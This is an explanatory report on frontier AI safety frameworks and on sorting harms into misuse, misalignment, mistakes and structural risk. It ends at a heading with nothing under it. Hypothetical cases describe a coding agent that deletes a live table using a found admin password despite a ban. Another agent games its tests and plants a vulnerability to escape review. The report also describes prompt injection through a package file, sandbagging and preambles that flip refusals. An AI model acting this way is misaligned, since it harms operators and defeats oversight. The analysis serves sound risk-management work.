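# Accidental and intentional harm in frontier AI risk frameworks, and what developers test as a result

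## What frontier AI frameworks are and why the cause of a harm matters for testing

A frontier AI framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe harms from its most capable models it watches for, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Many developers also have broader risk policies for matters such as bias or privacy, and reserve the framework for very large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes this as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all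 had their own frameworks.

Developers sort the harms in these policies largely by cause. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Misalignment is when a model takes a harmful action that it has the information to recognise as unintended by its developer. A mistake is when a model causes harm without recognising that its action will do so. Misuse counts as intentional harm, while misalignment and mistakes count as accidental because no person intended the result. The cause matters for testing because a test that is informative about one cause can be nearly useless for another. To learn whether a criminal could build a weapon with a model's help, a tester measures what the model can do at its best. That measurement is little help in judging whether the same model would delete a customer's database because it misread an instruction.

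### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

The first such policy, from Anthropic (2023), took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left out slower social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. Anthropic modelled its commitments on a scheme that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR, were then developing. A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, the group published a primer, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023), which defines such a policy by the level of ability that a developer can handle safely with its present protections and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR also expected voluntary commitments would not be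 enough. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish frameworks. According to the government's press release, the companies would state when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and in the most extreme case would not develop or deploy a model at all. The government gave misuse by "bad actors" as its example of a risk to measure. Four more companies had signed by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies.

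Frontier AI frameworks have divided risks by cause from the start. In 2023, Anthropic named two sources of catastrophe, misuse and autonomy. The second covered models that spread and act against the intent of their designers or users, and so become dangerous "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". Each source had its own route to ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which it loosely patterned on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. For misuse, the company would judge whether access to the model substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. For autonomy, it set a threshold of 50% aggregate success on a list of tasks that serve as early signs of a model's ability to replicate itself. It put the tests for the two sources in separate appendices. Both thresholds concern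 ability, and the autonomy threshold does not cover whether a model that could replicate itself would try to do so.

### Threshold, test, safeguard

Frameworks typically have what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "if-then" structure. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must do more testing or strengthen its safeguards. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as METR reproduces it, set a threshold at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If testers find that a new model has reached that point, the developer needs stronger barriers against dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

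Once a model has crossed the ability threshold, the developer applies a second one, which is whether safeguards bring the remaining risk low enough to release the model or train it further. OpenAI also grades ability by level. A model at its High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at its Critical level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. This arrangement is meant to keep developers from spending heavily on protections against abilities that no model yet has, and from rushing to build those protections after such a model appears.

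In practice, not every policy follows the full scheme. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Much also depends on how a developer words the "if", because a harm with no written threshold triggers no response, and a threshold defined only by ability does not cover how a model tends to behave.

### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) calls this a maximal capability evaluation. Testers usually run it before the developer adds guardrails, because a refusal would hide an ability the model has. They may also retrain the model, refine their prompts or give it extra tools. They are supposed to assume a particular attacker, such as someone who has stolen the weights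 but lacks the computing power to retrain the model much, rather than one with unlimited resources.

Suppose, for example, experts believe that novices can't make a pathogen because they lack laboratory skill. The tester then checks whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a bottleneck assessment. Comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe takes fewer resources. Simulating the core steps of an attack with novices, only some of whom have the model, takes more. This simulation measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. The Forum's taxonomy lists uplift studies separately because they measure people as well as models.

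Once protections are in place, a safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold when someone tries to defeat them. For example, if a developer has trained a model to refuse help with novel pathogens, a tester plays the attacker and rewords or disguises the request until the model complies or the tester runs out of ideas. Some safeguard tests look for general weaknesses, such as a phrasing that gets past every protection at once, and others focus on one field. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to repeat safeguard tests whenever they train the model further, add a tool or build the model into a larger system.

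A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to cause harm. For example, a tester might ask a model to repair a faulty program and leave it free to edit the checks that decide whether the repair worked. The model is able to fix the fault or rewrite the checks, and the test shows which it does. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy does not include this kind of test. The Forum's 2025 report on capability assessments put model alignment outside its scope, though it noted that some developers test whether models can deceive people or undermine control. A textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), treats capability and propensity as separate properties to evaluate. *Thinking about What Are Propensity Evaluations?*, an undated working draft by Maxime, Jaime and colleagues, defines a propensity evaluation as one that finds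 which kinds of behaviour a model prioritises over others.

A test suited to one cause of harm may not suit another. In misuse, a person intends the harm, so testers mainly need to know how much the model would help that person and whether safeguards would block that help. The model's usual good behaviour offers little protection if a determined user can get around it. In misalignment, there may be no harmful request for a filter to catch, so testers have to find out what the model does unprompted and then whether it is able to do serious damage. A high capability score is a warning sign for misuse, but harmful mistakes can result from low capability. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in a footnote that "the limitations of capabilities can also pose risks to safety". For example, a model that reads medical scans badly can harm patients.

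### Two kinds of engineering, and the words they left behind

The Frontier Model Forum traces the methods of these frameworks to safety engineering and security engineering. Safety engineers deal with failures that have no adversary behind them, such as a stuck valve or a faulty sensor reading. Such failures leave records, and in nuclear engineering analysts can often estimate risk from how often components have failed before. Security engineers deal with an adversary who adapts. A burglar who finds the door locked tries the window, so last year's count of forced doors is a poor guide to future break-ins. Security engineers therefore start by describing the attacker. Threat modelling, the step-by-step account of who or what could cause a harm and how, comes to AI from cybersecurity and national security.

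Early papers on AI risk covered either accidental or intentional harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents, which it described as situations where a designer had some objective in mind and the resulting system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorted accidents by whether the designer had written down the wrong objective, had the right objective but found it impractical to check often, or had the right objective but poor training data. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, it may cover the mess with something it cannot see through. If it has never encountered a pet, it may wash one with soap. In 2016 "accident" covered both cases, although covering the mess is closer to what developers now call misalignment, while washing the pet is a mistake.

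Amodei and colleagues set aside two related subjects, security and abuse, and distinguished them in a footnote. They used "security" for an attack on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition program, and "abuse" for an attack by a system that the criminal controls, such as a program trained to break into websites. The distinction is still useful because people now use "security risk" for either, so a reader of a framework has to check which one the developer means. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), compares three of the accident categories with real cases, with particular attention to the parts of each case that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

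Two years after the accidents paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), whose twenty-six authors included Amodei, surveyed intentional harm. It covered only cases in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine another party's security, and contrasted these with the unintended harm discussed in the safety literature. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to borrow methods from computer security, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system before a real enemy does. Red teaming is now a standard method in the Forum's taxonomy. The vocabulary had not yet settled, and they called algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of misuse, which would be close to a contradiction in most current frameworks. They deliberately excluded threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competitors who cut corners on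 safety to stay ahead.

Allan Dafoe, one of the twenty-six, returned to that omission a year later. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the split between misuse and accident as by then the prevailing approach. They objected that both categories focus only on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They used the term "structural risk" for the remaining harms, which arise when a technology changes the situation in which people act. For example, on one reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended.

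Their more telling case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. A test of the vision system alone would have missed both the disabled brake and the pressures that led engineers to disable it. Frontier AI frameworks have a similar gap, because nearly everything they prescribe is a test of a model or its safeguards. However, Google DeepMind's later division of risks into four causes does include structural ones.

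Negligent harm is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. In the comments under a post on the web forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader put negligent but unintended harm somewhere between the two. Rohin Shah replied that the word "accident" does not have to excuse anyone, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah's reading suits a framework better, because a developer's carelessness affects liability but makes little difference to which test would have found the fault.

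### More weight on misuse than in aviation

Developers have drawn more on the security tradition than on the safety tradition. The Frontier Model Forum noted in June 2025 that frontier AI frameworks tend to focus more on misuse than is common in other sectors. Risk management in industries such as aviation centres on product safety and preventing unintended failures.

The threat models that METR lists for the twelve policies support the Forum's description, which concerned its own members' field and gave no counts. Every policy covers some kind of misuse. Meta lists only cyber, chemical and biological threats, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, lists only biological and cyber ones. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI name misalignment or loss of control as a category. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Some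 others list related threats under headings such as autonomous replication. Mistakes hardly appear, and the closest entry is Cohere's "harmful outputs", which includes insecure code.

Developers focus on misuse partly because it is easier to study. Weapons and cyberattacks have a history, whereas the Frontier Model Forum describes risks from autonomous behaviour as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. Frontier models are also general-purpose, so an ability that speeds up drug discovery may also lower the barrier to making a biological weapon. Aircraft makers don't face this problem in the same form. These are good reasons to test hard for misuse, but weaker reasons to test less for other harms, because a danger can be large even if the methods for assessing it are immature. Threat modelling also tilts testing towards misuse. The Forum defines it as working out how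 "threat actors" might use a model. Although the Forum allows analysts to start from an ability and ask how it might inadvertently lead to harm, those who start with a list of adversaries will mostly find deliberate harms.

This makes classification the first job for anyone who drafts or reviews a framework. If a drafter classifies a misalignment risk as misuse, the developer will spend its effort testing filters against an attacker who does not exist. The drafter next decides whether the harm belongs in the framework (the Forum considers, among other things, whether it adds risk beyond existing tools and whether the damage would be irreversible) and ranks it against the other harms included. The drafter then chooses tests, works out what the law requires, and finally checks the result against real events, including the many incidents of 2026.

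## Classifying a harm by whose intention caused it

Most harms fall into one of four categories, depending on their cause. If a person intended the harm, it is misuse. If nobody did, but the model had the information to recognise that its developer did not intend the action, it is misalignment. If the model lacked that information, the harm is a mistake if there was a single faulty act and a structural risk if there was not.

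The four categories come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. The paper defines this as a system that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, defended the word "accident" on LessWrong, and Allan Dafoe, a co-author, argued for a structural category in 2019. They intend the categories to cover harms from AI in general, so the scheme also works on small examples.

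Shah and colleagues define the categories but do not say which to apply first. The order matters because the definitions overlap. A model that helps an attacker may well have the information to recognise that its developer would object. If a drafter checked for misalignment first, many successful attacks would count as misalignment, and the analysis would leave out the attacker.

### What each category covers

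Shah and colleagues limit misuse to harm that a user intends and the developer does not. They count modifying and deploying a system as using it, so a thief who retrains stolen weights is a user. This excludes intentional harm by a developer that builds a model to cause it, because the developer intends the harm. The gap probably matters more to a regulator than to a company writing its own policy.

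The definition of misalignment depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, which short versions of the scheme don't explain. The summary website for the report, *Risk Areas*, describes misalignment as actions that the system "knows the developer didn't intend", which suggests that the model is aware of what it is doing. The full report uses a much wider test, under which a harmful output counts as misaligned if the system produced it for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The model doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it.

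Extrinsic reasons come from the system's surroundings. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. Nobody told the system about the funeral, so the joke is a mistake. If the user had first mentioned the funeral, the same joke could count as misalignment.

This broad test includes cases that few people would call misaligned. A lending model that rejects more applicants from minority groups qualifies, because some part of the model changes its assessment according to the applicant's group. Flattery also qualifies, and Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. A third example is a stock-trading model whose trainers reward profit and punish insider trading only when they catch it. The model may come to "honestly believe"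 that its trades are legitimate, but it still counts as misaligned.

Under the wide test, a drafter does not have to prove that a model had a motive. But a developer that commits to testing for misalignment in this sense also commits to testing for bias and flattery, which most frontier frameworks leave to other policies. A drafter who means only the severe cases should say so in the definition.

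Shah and colleagues also require that a mistake cause harm directly, through a short run of outputs. For example, an agent that runs a power grid may cause a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. The run has to be short so that the surroundings stay roughly constant during it. Structural risks build up over longer periods, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not prevent them. Shah and colleagues give the example of a society that stops revising its values because everyone takes moral advice from the same AI assistant.

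Shah and colleagues also say that structural causes work slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. This doesn't hold for every harm without a single culprit. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which every part of a tightly coupled system works as intended and small failures still combine into a disaster. Chin gives the example of a highly optimised supply chain, where a minor disruption sets off a rapid collapse. A similar cascade among AI agents would have no single faulty act behind it and would leave no time for correction. It would not fit well into either of the last two of Shah and colleagues' four areas, which they acknowledge are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

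### One deleted table, three causes

Suppose a company gives a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, access to its servers. One evening the agent deletes the table that holds customers' orders. The server log records a single delete command from an account with the right permissions. Any of three histories could lie behind it:

- An attacker has taken over an employee's account and tells the agent to wipe the orders.
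- An engineer asks the agent to finish a software update by the evening, and the orders table blocks the update. The agent's instructions forbid changes to live data without approval. The agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in with it and deletes the table.
- An engineer asks the agent to delete "the old orders table", meaning a disused backup. The company has since added a newer table, so the agent takes "old" to mean the original. Nothing it can read shows that the billing department still uses the original.

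The hijacked account is a case of misuse. The borrowed password is a case of misalignment, because the engineer wanted only the update and the agent's instructions included the ban. It counts as misalignment even if the agent wasn't trying to cause damage. The misread order is a mistake.

A small change in the facts can move the misread order into another category. Suppose a note in the agent's instructions had said that billing still used the original table, and the agent deleted the table anyway. Under the intrinsic-reason test, the category could depend on whether that fact was represented inside the model when the agent acted. An investigator would have to examine the model's internal activity, and in 2025 Shah and colleagues thought the science of doing so was too immature for checks of this kind. A drafter is better off asking whether the information was in the material the agent had,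 because the records can answer that.

Shah and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which developers reward a coding agent according to how many of its proposed code changes go live. The agent learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, so it writes weak tests that its own work will pass. Once the developers trust it with wider permissions, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it publish code without review. Unlike the agent that borrowed a password to cut a corner on one task, this one pursues a goal over a long period and works against the people overseeing it. Shah and colleagues consider short-term cases easier to identify and fix, and expect that long-term goals could lead to severe harm.

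### Where other schemes put misalignment

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT, records several facts about each risk instead of assigning it to one category. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 published taxonomies and frameworks, and codes three causal variables for the 1,480 risks that had enough detail. Entity is whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that causes the risk. Intent is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether it occurs before or after deployment.

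The catalogue classifies 35% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The intent behind the rest was unclear in the sources. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The other 21% come from interaction between the two or have an unclear cause (the figures are rounded). They place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it. The even split on intent has lasted as the catalogue has grown. *The AI Risk Repository*, an earlier preprint by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), counted 1,612 risks and classified 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional.

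These percentages measure what authors write about, since the catalogue does not record how likely or severe each risk is. The coding is also less reliable than the figures suggest, because Slattery and colleagues did not have two people code every risk independently and have not tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The split is somewhat different for reported incidents. An undated page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* tags 51% of them as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. The true share of intentional harm could be lower, because a faked video usually has a culprit and gives journalists a story, while a model's inconspicuous error may never reach the news.

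Even so, the catalogue is a useful check on frontier frameworks, which give misuse more weight than the wider literature does. Part of the difference arises because the catalogue includes everyday harms that frontier frameworks leave out, such as unfair treatment and over-reliance on chatbots.

Misalignment is hard to code in the MIT scheme because the definition of intent does not specify whose goal it refers to. The agent that borrowed a password expected the table to disappear, so the outcome was intentional by the agent's goal but unintentional by the engineer's. It is also unclear which entity caused the harm. A second MIT taxonomy, which sorts risks by type of harm, has an entry for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. Slattery and colleagues note there that people may introduce such behaviour during design. On that reading, a human caused the harm before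 deployment.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the science, sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" here means broad effects on society, while the EU AI Act gives the phrase a different, legal meaning. Misalignment involves no malicious user and doesn't depend on the combined effect of many systems, so it falls under malfunctions, together with mistakes. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI separate misalignment from mistakes, sorting risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Cohere's framework divides risks into only two groups.

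| History behind the deleted table | Google DeepMind | MIT causal variables | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account | Misuse | Human, intentional | Malicious use |
| Borrowed password | Misalignment | AI; intentional by the agent's goal, unintentional by the engineer's | Malfunction |
| Misread order | Mistake | AI, unintentional | Malfunction |

The label "malfunction" can mislead a drafter about which methods to use, because it suggests a broken part. A broken part doesn't look for workarounds, as the agent in the example did when it found a password after its own permissions ran out. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system as an adversary. They want developers to train it well and then treat it as an untrusted insider, with the access controls, logging and isolated environments that a security team would use for a suspect employee. This accidental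 harm therefore needs tools from both safety and security engineering.

### Careless users and planted instructions

Suppose a hurried engineer gives the coding agent administrator rights, switches off the prompts that ask for approval and types "clean this up". The agent deletes the orders table. The engineer was negligent but meant no harm, so this isn't misuse. If nothing available to the agent showed that the table was in use, the agent made a mistake. If its instructions listed the table as live data, the case is misalignment, even though the engineer had removed the safeguards.

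Google DeepMind's scheme has no category for harm caused by human carelessness, but the MIT scheme lets a coder classify such harm as "human" and "unintentional". Recording this cause helps identify remedies on the human side. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest training agents to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, and a company could make that check impossible to switch off for live data. If engineers at hundreds of firms switch off approvals because their competitors work faster without them, the cause becomes structural, since one engineer being careful would not change the outcome.

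In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a stranger hides a line of text in a public software package, telling any agent that reads it to delete the largest database table it can reach. An engineer asks an agent to install the package, and the agent obeys the hidden line. The harm is intentional because a person meant it, but Shah and colleagues define misuse by what the user intends, and here the user is a victim. A drafter who copies that definition may end up with safeguards that inspect only users' requests, which would miss this attack because the engineer's request was harmless. It is safer to define misuse by whether anyone, not just the user, set out to cause the harm.

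The agent's conduct matters too. The hidden line arrived in a package file, and the agent may have had enough information to recognise that the engineer had not written it. If so, the developer needs to fix a fault in the model as well as keep the attacker out. Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to combine causes in this way. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights. They advise developers to apply the remedies for each cause involved.

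### When nobody can see the purpose

Unlike the reader of these examples, a deployed model doesn't know what everyone intended. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two requests on three leading models. Both requests asked the model to use a set of cloud credentials to find files that probably contain passwords, download them and erase the day's activity logs. The requests differed only in a preamble about the purpose, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. One pair of requests can't show how often models behave this way, but it does show a weakness, because an attacker can write whichever preamble works.

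Linder and colleagues, most of whom did the work at the AI security company Irregular, conclude that stated purpose is unreliable evidence. They propose that developers judge a request by its technical content, on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

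They illustrate the first property with the example of a private codebase. Scanning the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw is a meaningful part of an attack, and finding targets online and running the exploits against them is nearly all of it.

The expert raters judged that answering the password request would carry out core steps of a theft, with moderate potential harm and limited value to defenders. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's plain-language summary of the work, sketches a strict policy that allows only requests with low potential harm and at least moderate defensive value. That policy would rule out the password request with either preamble. Irregular concedes that the policy would also block many legitimate requests from defenders.

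Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. Experts have to rate requests by hand until somebody builds an automatic classifier. The method also judges each request alone, so an attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, as the attackers did in an incident known as GTG-1002. The method still takes some account of intent, because it treats a request that legitimate users rarely make as a weak sign of malice.

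A user's stated purpose is still some evidence of intent. Attackers can easily pose as defenders, but few defenders would claim bad intent, so a safeguard can reasonably count such an admission against the user while giving little credit for an innocent explanation.

How far hidden intent undermines classification by intent depends on who is classifying. People drafting a framework don't have to detect anyone's purpose, because they assume one when they write a threat model. For example, they might suppose that an attacker has an employee's password and work out what follows. Hidden intent is a problem for a filter that must answer a request within seconds and for an investigator who has only the logs, because both may have to act even if the cause is never established.

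### Different remedies, sometimes in conflict

Shah and colleagues chose their categories because the remedies differ, as they do for the coding agent. The company can guard against a hijacked account by verifying identities, restricting dangerous functions to vetted users and monitoring for signs of an attack. Filters on requests would not catch the agent that borrowed a password or the one that misread its order. The first needs better training and closer oversight, while the second needs more context or more ability, or a separate check on each action before it takes effect. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes largely to ordinary safety engineering.

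The cause also determines what a tester has to examine. Misalignment is a property of the model, so for a given set of inputs a tester can in principle assess it by examining the model alone. To assess misuse or mistakes, the tester also has to know who will use the model and in what setting.

Separate categories also help developers notice when reducing one kind of harm can increase another. A more capable agent misreads fewer orders but is more useful to an attacker. An agent that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is less likely to use a password without permission but, unless its developer adds other protections, more likely to obey a hijacker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this argument about future general-purpose agents. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly raise the risk of misuse, though alignment methods need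 not do so in principle. They recommend adding robustness, controls on what the AI can do and, above all, good governance. A developer with only one category for dangerous behaviour could easily miss the trade-off, while one with separate categories can check for it by repeating its misuse tests after each round of alignment training.

Intent alone is a coarse way to classify harms. Chin treats it as one of seven dimensions of a risk. Another is competency, which is whether a model does harm by succeeding at something or by failing at it. No person intended harm in either the borrowed-password case or the misread-order case, but the agent in the first was highly competent and the agent in the second was not. A drafter who recorded only that both harms were unintentional would miss that difference, which affects how to read a capability score.

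A more serious objection is that many remedies work whatever the cause. If the company had kept frequent backups out of the agent's reach, none of the three histories would have ended in lasting damage. Shah and colleagues list monitoring and access restrictions as defences against both misuse and misalignment. The tests overlap too. In what they call a control evaluation, testers prompt or retrain a model to attempt harm and see how far it gets. Shah and colleagues describe this as an extension of the red teaming used against misuse. A company that gives each cause to a separate team may build the same defence twice, or not at all because each team left it to the other.

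Some of the incidents of 2026 fit several categories at once because their causes combined. Slattery and colleagues accept that sorting risks into human and AI causes is a simplification, since many harms come from human decisions and system behaviour together. A drafter can allow for this by asking the remaining questions even after answering yes to one. If an attacker was involved, the harm was intentional, but it is still worth asking whether the agent had the information to recognise the attack and whether pressure across the industry had removed a safeguard.

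It also helps to classify the paths to a harm rather than the harm itself. Chin calls mapping these paths "risk pathway modeling" because not every path has a threat actor. If a framework lists damage to computer systems only under misuse, its developer will test for hijacked accounts but have no reason to test for borrowed passwords or misread orders.

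## Choosing which harms enter a framework

After classifying a harm, a drafter must decide whether it belongs in the frontier AI framework or in one of the developer's ordinary policies. The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI have each published criteria for that decision. Neither list requires a harm to be intentional, but in practice both favour deliberate harms. The criteria suit sudden disasters that a developer can foresee by testing a model's capabilities, and few accidents are both sudden and foreseeable in this way.

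### Two lists of criteria

The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks that share four features:

- Marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already offer. For example, it might let unskilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before.
- Severity and scale: the harm could be catastrophic for public safety or security.
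- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm. The harm can be unlikely, as long as the path isn't mere speculation.
- Velocity or irreversibility: the harm could strike at once or be impossible to undo, usually with too little warning for the developer to react.

OpenAI's list is stricter. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, an area of ability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk meets five criteria. OpenAI tests Tracked Categories at every release that the framework covers and prepares safeguards for them in advance. The criteria are:

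- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using older tools, such as those of 2021.
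- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI's "measurable" criterion has no counterpart in the Forum's list. It depends on the developer's ability to measure a harm rather than on the harm itself, so a real danger can fail it because nobody yet knows how to test for it. OpenAI has a second tier for such cases, called Research Categories, which covers areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these areas.

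The lists also differ on severity, since OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is about ten times the Forum's.

A third difference is the baseline against which a new model's risk is measured. OpenAI uses the tools available in a past year, while the Frontier Model Forum describes an unsettled debate over whether to use a fixed baseline or whatever is currently on the market. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady but can put a careful developer at a disadvantage to less careful rivals, while a moving one can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI partly compromises between the two by allowing itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise and stay more protective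 than the rival.

### A pathogen and a blackout

Suppose a person with basic training in biology uses a model to make a known pathogen and releases it. This harm has all four of the Forum's features. The model gives a novice an ability that used to require expertise, an outbreak could kill many people, the path to harm is credible, and nobody can take a pathogen back once it spreads.

A novice making a known pathogen with a model's help also meets OpenAI's five criteria. The path is plausible, and OpenAI can measure the model's contribution by testing whether it supplies critical information at five stages, from conceiving a weapon to releasing it. An outbreak could reach the severity threshold and would be hard to remedy. The outcome is also "net new", because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if a new kind of actor can achieve it, and in 2021 experts could make known pathogens but novices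 couldn't. OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes almost exactly this case.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an accident in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If the blackout spread across a country in a cold winter and killed thousands of people, the harm would be severe, credible and fast. But it fails the marginal-risk criterion on the Forum's list unless the drafter can show that the agent makes such blackouts more likely or worse. Human operators and older control software overload lines too, and a good agent may do so less often.

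On OpenAI's list, the blackout fails earlier, at the "measurable" criterion. The agent lacked a maintenance record, and no test of the model's abilities can show whether a utility keeps its records up to date. A more capable agent might notice the gap and ask about it, so a higher score could mean less danger. OpenAI's thresholds, however, call for more safeguards as ability rises.

The blackout could reasonably count as a "net new" risk if forty utilities installed the same model and it made the same error in all of them on one night. Forty separate control rooms would be unlikely to fail together, so the scale would be new. The risk would still be hard to measure, because a tester would have to put the model in a realistic control room with realistic gaps in its information, which would test the deployment more than the model.

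Frameworks have a better reason to exclude accidents whose harm builds slowly. If a model gives hospitals slightly wrong drug doses, it could injure thousands of patients over several years. Each injury may be permanent, but hospitals would have time to notice the pattern and switch the model off, so ordinary monitoring suits this kind of harm. Excluding the blackout is harder to defend because it would come without warning.

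### How misalignment gets in

OpenAI's framework covers misalignment partly and indirectly. The first version had a category called model autonomy, which OpenAI split into three in 2025. AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, became a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories because OpenAI considered their threat models immature. Two more Research Categories cover sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than in real conditions, and attempts to undermine safeguards. For both, OpenAI looks at a model's propensity as well as its ability.

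OpenAI also plans separate safeguards for a "malicious user" and a "misaligned model". For the misaligned model, it may argue that the model can't carry out such tasks alone, that it has shown few signs of deception, or that its permissions keep it from doing damage. It may also argue that the model reliably understands and follows instructions, even vague ones. Evidence for that would also be relevant to some mistakes, such as the agent's misreading of "the old orders table".

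Among the High thresholds, however, only the one for cybersecurity requires these safeguards, and only for large-scale use inside the company. For a High model in another category, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards only as a potential response. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but criticised its dependence on the cybersecurity category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that dividing risks into malicious users and misaligned models leaves out both mistakes and dangers that arise among several AI systems.

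### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

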